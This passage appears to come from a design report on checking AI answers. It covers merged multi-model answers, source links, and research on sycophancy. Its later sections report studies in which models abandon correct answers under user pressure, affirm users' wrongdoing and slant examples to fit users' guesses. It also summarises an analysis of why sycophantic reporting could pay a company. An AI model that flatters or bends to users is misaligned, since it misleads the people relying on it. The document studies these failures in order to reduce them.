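For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models in place of human raters, after finding moderate agreement between the models' judgements and the students'. They scored explanations in a way that stops a rater who accepts everything from looking successful. They divided the answers into four groups:

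- right answers that the rater also judged correctly without the explanation
- right answers that the rater misjudged without it
- wrong answers that the rater also judged correctly without it
- wrong answers that the rater misjudged without it

The score is the rater's average accuracy with the explanation, giving each group equal weight. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because raters found it harder to recognise their wrong answers. One small model showed a similar pattern during training. On grade-school mathematics problems, raters caught 72% of its wrong answers in the hardest group before it was trained further on people's preferences, and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. This is a reason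 to take the third column of the table on hidden revision seriously, although the raters were models.

The researchers then rewrote the explanations from three small models in several ways, leaving the final answers unchanged. The table gives the range of changes in the score.

| Rewrite | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer, simpler or more formal style | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
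| Marking inconsistencies with alternative answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Marking claims that a stronger model had flagged | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Better style did not reliably help raters find errors. Comparing an answer with alternatives helped in mathematics, where an inconsistency often points to a particular faulty step. It did not reliably help with factual questions. These needed outside knowledge, because two answers may give different dates and contain nothing to show which is correct.

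In this experiment the outside knowledge came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than the ones whose answers it checked. A product that already uses one of the best models for its first answer can't get the same advantage by asking another model. It would have to get outside knowledge from documents, a database or a person.

### What a merged answer hides

A merged answer saves the user from reading several, but it can hide disagreement that would have prompted them to check the answer. In a blog series for executives, Thomson Reuters argues that AI advisers should preserve disagreement instead of delivering a consensus.

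How much the user loses depends on how well the synthesiser resolves disagreements. For example, the two models in the section on correlated errors are each right on 90 of 100 two-option questions. Both are wrong on 6, and they disagree on 8.

| Disputes settled correctly (of 8) | Merged answers right (of 100) | Wrong answers that a warning would expose | Right answers that a warning would cast doubt on |
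|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 94 | 0 | 8 |

A synthesiser that settles disagreements no better than chance does not improve accuracy, and it hides 4 errors. If it settles every disagreement correctly, it hides no errors, and a warning about the disagreements would only cast doubt on 8 right answers. The 6 errors that the models share also get through in every row.

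Hiding a disagreement can therefore be reasonable if the synthesiser is good and mistakes do little harm. Suppose it settles 6 of the 8 disputes correctly, and users don't act on an answer when they see a warning. The warnings then lose them the benefit of 6 right answers and spare them the harm of 2 wrong ones, so warning them is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. That is often the case for questions about visas or medicines, but rarely for trivia. A designer who plans to hide disagreements needs to measure how often the synthesiser settles them correctly, because users can't tell this from a confident merged answer.

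An alternative is to show the user everything, as Microsoft's Model Council does. The strongest objection is that most people won't read two full answers. Many participants in the film-review and Nobel studies seemed to skim what they were given, and two research reports are much more to read. Many users will probably read the summary and perhaps one of the reports, so for them Model Council works much like a merged answer with the originals attached.

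That makes the summary the most important part of either design. The originals still matter, because a user who doubts the summary can check it against them. But the summary has to give the user a reason to look, and a synthesiser can fail to do that in several ways:

- It can drop a detail that only one answer contains. With three models, a rule of keeping what most answers have in common would remove an ESTA requirement that only one model had mentioned.
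- It can blend conflicting statements. "A permit is required" and "no permit is required" become "you may need a permit", which looks like a cautious finding although neither model had reached it.
- It can treat silence as disagreement, or as agreement. An answer that leaves out the ESTA has neither confirmed nor denied that travellers need one.
- It can settle a conflict in favour of the better-written answer without any evidence about the fact in dispute.

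### A summary that keeps the disagreement visible

A designer can reduce these failures by having the synthesiser compare the answers in a separate step before it writes the summary. The synthesiser first lists every statement in each answer that affects what the user should do, then marks each one as present in both answers, in only one, or contradicted by the other. When it writes the summary, it keeps any statement that could change the user's decision, even if only one answer contains it. Ordinary software can check that each statement links to a passage in the original answer, but it can't detect statements the synthesiser missed.

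Suppose that two models have told Mery Caldass that she doesn't need a visa for Puerto Rico, and only the second has mentioned the ESTA. A synthesiser that looked for common ground might write: "Spanish citizens do not need a visa for a short holiday in Puerto Rico. Make sure your travel documents are in order." Both sentences are true, and she would still miss the flight. A better summary would read:

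> **You may not be able to board without an ESTA, so it's best to check before you travel.** According to both answers, you don't need a visa for a short holiday. According to the second, you must also get an ESTA, an online travel authorization, before you board. The first answer doesn't cover this. To settle it, you can check the US government's ESTA page or ask your airline. Both answers assume that you have a Spanish passport and are travelling as a tourist.

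The unresolved point comes first because many people will read no further. The summary reports agreement only on the visa, and it doesn't exaggerate the conflict by implying that the first answer denied the ESTA requirement. The last line states an assumption behind both answers that comparing them would not reveal. If the assumption is wrong, she can correct it and ask again.

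## Using source links as the check

The improved summary at the end of the previous section refers Caldass to the US government's ESTA page to settle the point the two models left open. A source link offers the same kind of check on a single answer, because the user can compare the assistant's claim with a page someone else wrote. That page can therefore be more independent than a second model with similar training. But the assistant usually chooses the page, and the user has to compare it with the claim.

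### What has to go right

A link corrects a wrong answer only if five steps succeed. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Wrong answers left (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | 95% | 95 |
| The page covers the disputed claim | 80% | 76 |
| The page is right, and so contradicts the answer | 75% | 57 |
| The user opens the page | 10% | 6 |
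| The user finds the passage, understands it and changes their mind | 70% | 4 |

The link would correct only 4 of the 100 wrong answers. Making the first three steps perfect would raise this to 7, while getting 60% of users to open the page would raise it to 24.

The third step is harder than it looks because an assistant that searches the web may have taken its mistake from the page it links to, and that page will then confirm it. A link helps when the assistant misread a good page, overlooked part of it or answered from memory.

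*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a successful source check from a preliminary study with 16 people. ChatGPT had to calculate how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and it assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the result at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and gave the right answer.

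### Whether the page supports the answer

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined 1,517 references that nine assistants gave in reply to 30 questions in July 2025. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on five criteria, including relevance, accuracy and the authority of the source. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average total, 15.5 out of 20, and Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.7.

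References from the Chinese model Qwen scored lowest for relevance (2.0) and accuracy (2.3) but second highest for authority (3.2). This may be partly because the researchers gave nonexistent references the lowest mark for relevance and accuracy but judged their authority from the details provided. An invented article attributed to a reputable publisher could therefore still score well for authority. Users who judge a link by the publisher's name could be misled in the same way.

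These scores describe the linked pages but don't measure whether each page supports the sentence it accompanies. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of news answers, tested six models that were instructed to cite their sources. The share of replies with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, but how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy or how well its sources supported its answers. The audit also cites growing evidence that citations in AI answers "routinely fail to support the claims they accompany". The failure rate probably depends on the model and the topic, so a designer should check a sample of claims from the actual product against their linked pages.

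A real and relevant page can still mislead. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers change quickly. With web search, the best model, GPT-5.4, got 70% right. Many of the questions came from sets designed to defeat such models, so the error rate is higher than in ordinary use. The paper traced the failures of the two best models most often to conflicting pages, which misled the models even though they had usually found the information they needed.

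The assistant may well have found a page that would correct its answer, but it may link to the page that misled it instead. Hu and colleagues give the example of the record for Album of the Year wins. A page from before February 2024 has two people tied on four wins, which is out of date. A newer page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists but not overall. Both pages were correct when published, but a user could find support for a wrong answer in either one. Showing the page's date would help only with the older page.

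Links from a second provider may at least lead to different websites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that each AI search platform repeatedly cites a small set of websites, and that most platforms cite many sites that the others rarely or never cite. Two assistants are therefore less likely to rely on the same faulty page, although different sites can copy the same error. Because each platform favours a small set of sites, a mistake on one of them can also reach a large share of that platform's users.

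### How often people open links

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Searching online and reviewing the assistant's sources were among the most common methods, and comparing several chatbots was among the least common.

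Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to result pages with an AI Overview.

The two results are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in fifty verifies "some of the time". The 1% figure also covers only the first three links in each summary, and many searches are too trivial to need checking. But people also opened ordinary search results less often when a page had a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the type of query, though an observational study cannot show that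 the summaries caused it.

Experiments find higher rates of source checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked a chatbot their own questions and could hover over a citation number to see the web address. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of assistants' answers and recorded the students' clicks. The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* counted clicks on links beside answers to hard factual questions. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), two documents were in the same window as the AI's verdict, so people could open them without leaving the task.

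| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a cited source | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine assistants |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Clicking on at least one link | 22% to 28% of answers |
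| Warren, Shklovski and colleagues | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of people |

The last figure is a share of people, not of answers, and the tasks differed in many ways, so the table can't show how much the layout contributed. It does suggest that 10% is a high estimate for a bare link in everyday use. Even the students whose task was to judge accuracy rarely clicked, and most of them were satisfied with the answers.

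### How sources and explanations change reliance

The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* is the most useful here because it varied whether people saw links and measured their decisions. The 308 US participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The response came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. They could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

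| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one, while acceptance of right answers rose slightly. That rise was not statistically significant for answers without an explanation, but the difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers was.

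Most of the checks in earlier sections reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. In this experiment, sources reduced both, so by the formula in the first section they would help no matter how accurate the assistant was.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they had sources without an explanation, but removing the explanations would usually be a mistake. Based on the figures in the table, sources with an explanation lead to more correct decisions than sources alone whenever the assistant is right more than 57% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, adding the explanation leads to about 6 more correct decisions in 100. The advantage would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, which made the right answers look unusually implausible.

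Few of the participants did much checking. Of the 308, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer in these shares of cases:

- 37.0% when they had links and opened at least one
- 24.2% when they had links and opened none
- 19.5% when they had no links

Even people who opened a link kept the wrong answer 63% of the time. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some may not have addressed the mistake directly, because the researchers found the links for wrong answers by asking the AI search engine Perplexity why the wrong answer was right.

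Participants opened links for a quarter of the wrong answers. If reading explains the whole difference between 37.0% and 24.2%, it corrected only about 3 wrong answers in 100, close to the 4 in the invented example. People who chose to click may also have already been more careful. Those who had links but didn't open them did slightly better than those who had none. Reading can't explain that difference, which may be due to chance.

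The researchers also noticed that 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

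### Whether unread links add false credibility

If most people never open links, a row of them might make a wrong answer look well researched. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI search answers to questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some saw no references, some saw valid ones, and some saw invented or broken ones.

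References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and bad references raised both as much as good ones. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, one citation raised trust as much as five, but people trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones. When people checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without any. People may see from a random web address that it belongs to another topic, whereas an invented reference can look suitable.

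The objection is right about trust. In the experiment with Theta, links also raised people's confidence when the answer was wrong. For wrong answers without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But the links also reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted.

That reassurance applies only to good links, because the pages in the Theta experiment were mostly accurate. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people made correct decisions, so we can't tell from their study how many wrong answers people accept because of a bad link. But a link that raises trust without leading anywhere useful has no obvious benefit. Designers should therefore remove broken and irrelevant links, even if few people click on them.

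In the experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues, 5,151 people rated an example chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Source labels and statements of the AI's confidence had only small effects on their first impressions. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but most users never get that feedback.

### Putting the evidence in the same window

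The 208 participants in the study by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues each judged eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim, with a percentage for its certainty, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then either use the verdict or choose to do more research. The researchers compared three versions:

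- an explanation of why the system had reached its verdict
- an explanation of why it was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents
- no explanation beyond the verdict and the percentage

Participants used 73% of the system's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither rate differed significantly between the three groups. Explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. Some participants used the explanation as a summary of the evidence, while others compared it with the documents and found mistakes in the system's reasoning. Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, reprinted the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

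The 36% is hard to compare with the overreliance in the Theta experiment, though it looks much better. Participants here could choose more research instead of committing to an answer, and they had up to five minutes per claim, which was plenty of time to read. The study shows that people will read evidence placed in front of them, but it doesn't show how much the evidence improved their decisions, because every group had access to the documents.

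It also shows that some participants, who weren't told the names of the sources, treated statistics as a sign of a respectable one. A passage full of numbers may therefore persuade people more than it should, so the publisher's name should appear beside it.

### Full documents, passages and model-written explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a document to show people checking an AI system's work. The system had extracted details from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the details with plausible wrong ones, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. The 162 participants then decided whether each detail was correct.

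One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the question and answer, and the third had an explanation by a language model. The last two rows of the table follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
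| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, but people made very different mistakes with each. People with the model's explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people with the passages rejected more of the right ones. Perhaps they rejected any answer that the three paragraphs did not clearly confirm. That would work well for "Alberta", which the article never mentions, but badly for a correct summary that draws on the whole text. People judged lists and summaries more accurately with the full PDF than with the model's explanation, but the format made no clear difference for simple facts.

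Irons and colleagues regard passages as a good compromise between speed and accuracy, but whether they are depends on how often the assistant is wrong. By the break-even formula, passages lead to more correct decisions than the model's explanation only if more than about 26% of answers are wrong. If 10% were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would decide correctly 92% of the time with the explanation, 89% with the PDF and 84% with the passages. If they accepted every answer, they would decide correctly 90% of the time.

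The result changes when mistakes do a lot of harm. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, as in the first section's example, passages are better than the explanation when more than about 3% of answers are wrong. Passages therefore suit a question about entry rules or medicines better than one about film trivia.

The comparison also puts model-written explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer. A reviewer free to disagree, like those in the previous section, might have caught more errors.

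### Bare links, quoted passages and marked claims

These results suggest different uses for three common designs.

| Design | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare link | Open the page and find the relevant part | Few people open it |
| Quoted passage beside the claim | Read a few sentences | The passage may leave out something important |
| Claim-by-claim marking | Look at the marked claim, then at its evidence | A mark can replace checking |

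Warren, Eser and colleagues showed mock-ups to eight chatbot users, who preferred excerpts tied to particular claims over plain links because excerpts took less effort to check. They also preferred evidence that expanded within the conversation to evidence in a pop-up. One user said they probably wouldn't check a source if they were in a rush.

One kind of claim-by-claim marking links each claim to its own evidence. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), users could hover over a claim about a dataset to see the analysis steps behind it. Two online experiments suggested that this made people's judgements more sensitive to whether the evidence supported the claim. The researchers caution that they measured how accurate the claims seemed to people, not whether people made better decisions.

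The other version colours claims by the model's confidence. Li and Aral found that this lowered trust even when some of the text was green for high confidence. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, which suggests that they discounted it instead of checking it. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers, which is much the same drawback as a bare second verdict has.

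For most factual questions, the best starting point seems to be a short quotation beside the claim, with the publisher, the date and a link to the full page. Ordinary software can check whether the link works and whether the quoted words appear on the page, but it can't easily detect whether the quotation leaves out an important condition.

Caldass could have been misled this way. An assistant asked to support the claim "You don't need a visa" might have quoted a sentence about visa-free travel and left out the next one, about the ESTA. A designer can reduce this risk by searching for passages with the user's broader question ("What do I need before I fly to Puerto Rico?") instead of the assistant's answer, and by including any conditions that appear nearby on the page. An answer that summarises a long document should link directly to the full text.

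When the software finds no page that supports a claim, it should leave the link out and state that it found no source. In the Theta experiment, 29 people wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when it came without sources. If a product links to a loosely related page instead, users lose that warning.

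## Protecting users from answers that agree with them too readily

Most of the errors discussed so far come from gaps in what a model knows or finds, but sycophantic errors start with the user's own message. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user asks about the evidence and adds that fasting has a lot of scientific backing, and the assistant agrees that the evidence is encouraging. The other user adds that fasting is mostly a fad, and the assistant agrees that the case for it looks weak. If both users paste their messages into a second chatbot, it may also agree with each of them.

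The user's opinion can also be hidden in the question. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic reply describes the science as complex and still debated, without ever saying that vaccines cause autism. A user could easily mistake this for balance, but the scientific consensus firmly rejects the link.

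### Why a second model may bend the same way

Suppose a user states a hunch on each of 100 two-option questions and is right on 60 of them. Without the hunch, the assistant would answer 90% of the questions correctly, so it would disagree with 36 of the 40 wrong hunches and 6 of the 60 right ones. Suppose it gives way to the user in half of these disagreements.

| | Wrong hunches (40) | Right hunches (60) |
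|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees with the user | 22 | 57 |
| Assistant would have disagreed without the hunch | 18 | 3 |

Giving in to users' hunches lowers the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 75%. A second model that sees the same conversation and gives in on the same questions catches none of the 22 wrong hunches that the first one confirmed. The same assistant, asked again without the hunch, catches 18 of them and raises only 3 false alarms. Asking the same model again did little about missing knowledge in the section on correlated errors, but it can greatly reduce sycophancy if the new question leaves out the hunch.

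Adding the first answer to the message can reduce accuracy. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave models probability problems followed by a wrong opinion labelled "My take". When the opinion was just a number, accuracy fell by 11% on average. It fell by 7% when the opinion included faulty reasoning written by the researchers, and by 34% when the faulty reasoning came from another model's wrong answer. A 34% fall would take a model from 60% correct to about 40%.

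### How readily models give way

In November 2026, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London published a test of AI models on climate questions. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers took correct answers from 15 models and challenged them, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. (That is a share of the changed answers, not of all the answers the researchers challenged.)

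Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the published report gives no results by model for this test. Illingworth then tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. No assistant changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false throughout. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is tiny, but it suggests that an average over 15 models may be a poor guide to the one a person uses.

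The type of question seems to matter even more than the model. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with extended reasoning switched off. Each model first answered a question that included no opinion. The user then pushed a particular answer for three turns, and the researchers counted how often the model ended up endorsing it.

| What the user pushed | Model endorsed it |
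|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refutable with one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refutable only by combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy or moral question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

In many of the conversations where models gave way on the harder puzzles, they did not know the answer. They gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could solve. The kind of pressure users applied made little difference, as appeals to authority or emotion worked no better than simple repetition.

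The 1.3% figure seems inconsistent with the UNESCO result, but the two studies used different models and questions. Yang and colleagues counted only replies that endorsed the user's answer, whereas a fall in accuracy could also include vaguer replies. UNESCO's researchers also used made-up evidence, which a model can't always check. When a user disputes a well-known fact merely by insisting, the lower figure is probably the better guide to current models.

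Which models look sycophantic depends on how the user pushes back. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models for verdicts on short moral stories, added one line from the user, and compared the new verdicts with those from identical conversations without the line. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than it did without the line. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without giving an opinion, the difference was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across the models, the two kinds of pressure produced almost unrelated rankings, so a second model chosen because it withstands "Are you sure?" may still follow stated opinions.

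Two simpler remedies, telling the model not to be sycophantic and letting it reason for longer, have mixed results. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that the instruction raised the share of correct answers from Qwen, one of the three models tested, by at most 7.2 points when the user had stated a wrong belief. When Yang and colleagues retested two models at maximum reasoning, endorsement of wrong answers to the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. But in the probability test by Avena and colleagues, reasoning gave no clear protection against a wrong opinion. Their problems were designed to mislead intuition, and the opinion came with the question, before the model had worked anything out.

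### Evidence that agreeable advice does harm

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. A chart on the news site The Decoder shows a human rate of 39% and model rates 38 to 55 points higher, so the 49% is apparently a difference in percentage points. If so, the models affirmed users' actions in nearly nine cases out of ten.

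Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Fortune (2026) describes two set-ups. In one, participants read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model, then wrote a letter to the other person involved. People who received validation were less likely to apologise, admit fault or try to repair the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said sycophantic replies affected even users who recognised the sycophancy. A label warning that the assistant tends to agree may therefore do little to protect users.

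*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. The study's 557 participants had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each round, participants stated a guess, such as "numbers that go up by two", and an AI model gave them another example. The share who had found the rule after three rounds depended on how the model chose its examples.

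| How the model behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random examples that ignored the guess | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Standard GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

Suppose a user thinks the rules "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and knows that one in 20 sets of even numbers goes up by two. If examples are drawn at random from those that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 20 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Seeing it should raise the user's belief in the narrow rule from 50% to 95%, and a second such example should raise it to 99.8%. But if the model chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the user's guess, the user would have seen it under either rule, so it is not evidence for either. A user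 who doesn't know how the model chose its examples becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

In the experiment, standard GPT-5.1 inflated people's confidence about as much as a model instructed to be sycophantic. The choice of evidence mattered more than praise. Praise alone was not obviously harmful, since people whose model flattered them did no worse than people with the standard model. Having the model ignore a person's guess also worked about twice as well as having it contradict the guess, which is a reason to prefer a neutral second opinion to a devil's advocate.

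### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a study of 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting share prices and giving money to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after a chat with an AI model, after a chat with a version told to be more sycophantic, or without a chat.

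The standard model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chat, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Both effects are small, but Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected advice to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart compared with no chat.

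The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with less sycophantic advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can be worse than impartial advice and still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's data fit this explanation, because adding sycophancy reduced the effect of the advice.

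The assistant also had more to offer in their experiment than in the number game. It could explain how to weigh probabilities or mention an argument the user had missed, and choices moved closer together when it stated more objective facts and more opposing arguments. In the number game, it could only give examples, so slanting them removed nearly everything useful. In a personal conflict, it knows only one side's account and has few outside facts to make up for that.

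Experience with AI may also help. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to discount agreement. Sycophancy is still worth reducing, because a user who discounts all agreement also gives too little weight to the assistant when it agrees for good reasons.

### How selective checking can reward sycophancy

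The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. Cheng and Reshidi show mathematically that, even if nobody rewards agreement, a company could find sycophancy worthwhile because users check surprising answers more than expected ones.

Suppose a user expects a repair to cost $100, and the assistant finds evidence that suggests $160. An honest assistant moves from the user's expectation towards the evidence, and the more reliable its evidence, the further it moves:

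honest estimate = expected cost + *β* × (cost suggested by evidence − expected cost)

With weak evidence and *β* at 0.5, the honest estimate is $130. But the company advertises a better model, with *β* at 0.9, whose estimate would be $154. The user doesn't know how good the assistant is on repairs, and the company wants it to look as good as advertised.

If the user checks every answer equally often, the company does best when the assistant exaggerates. Bold answers are typical of a reliable model, so reporting more than the assistant's actual estimate of $130 helps the company's reputation. If the user mostly checks surprising answers, the company may do better when the assistant stays close to what the user expects. The user is less likely to check an estimate of $115 than one of $130, and a check tends to hurt a weaker model's reputation because its answers are usually further from the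 truth.

Three costs determine the balance. Let *T* be the distance between the user's expectation and the assistant's honest estimate, *r* the distance between that expectation and the answer it gives, and *α* the chance that the user checks an answer at that distance. The company minimises

*G* + *D* × average of *α* + average of *α*(*r* − *T*)² / 2*v*

*G* measures how much the assistant's usual spread of answers differs from that of the advertised model, and it favours bold answers. *D* is the average damage from checking an honest answer. If *α* rises with surprise, this term favours answers close to what the user expects. The last term is the extra damage when a check catches a distorted answer, and *v* is the uncertainty the advertised model would still have. Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting never minimises the total, whatever the user's checking habits.

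This result assumes an idealised company that knows how reliable its model is and sets its reporting policy in advance, so it doesn't show that any real company trains its assistant this way. But it suggests a weakness in a "Get a second opinion" button. Users will tend to press the button when an answer surprises them, and if only surprising answers get checked, a wrong answer is least likely to be caught when it agrees with the user. A check against sycophancy therefore has to cover answers the user was happy with, even though uniform checking creates its own incentive to exaggerate.

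### Asking again without the user's opinion

A product can run such a check in five steps:

1. Sort the user's message into facts, opinions and missing information.
2. Write a neutral question that keeps the facts and leaves out the opinions, including any built into the wording.
3. If the question involves another person, write a version from that person's side too, without inventing facts.
4. Send each version to a model in a new conversation, without the first answer or any stored memory of the user.
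5. Show the user what changed, and the neutral question that produced it.

For fasting, the neutral question might be "How does intermittent fasting compare with ordinary dieting for weight loss?" For vaccines, the question has to leave out the assumption as well as the opinion, as in "Do vaccines cause autism?"

A family quarrel needs all five steps. Suppose someone writes: "My sister lent me £600 last year and now she's suddenly demanding it back, right before my holiday. She earns twice what I do. I have the money but I need it for the trip, so I told her to wait until autumn, and she's stopped speaking to me. She's being unreasonable, isn't she?" The assistant replies that the timing does seem unfair and that it's reasonable to ask her to wait a few months.

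| In the message | What the product does with it |
|---|---|
| The loan, the two incomes, the savings and the holiday | Keeps them |
| "Suddenly demanding" | Changes it to "has asked for" |
| "She's being unreasonable, isn't she?" | Removes it |
| Any agreed repayment date, and why the sister wants the money now | Marks them as missing |

The neutral version does not reveal who is asking: "One sibling lent another £600 last year. The lender, who earns twice as much, has asked for it back. The borrower has the money but wants to spend it on a holiday and repay the loan in autumn. The lender has stopped speaking to the borrower. What would be fair, and what else would you need to know?"

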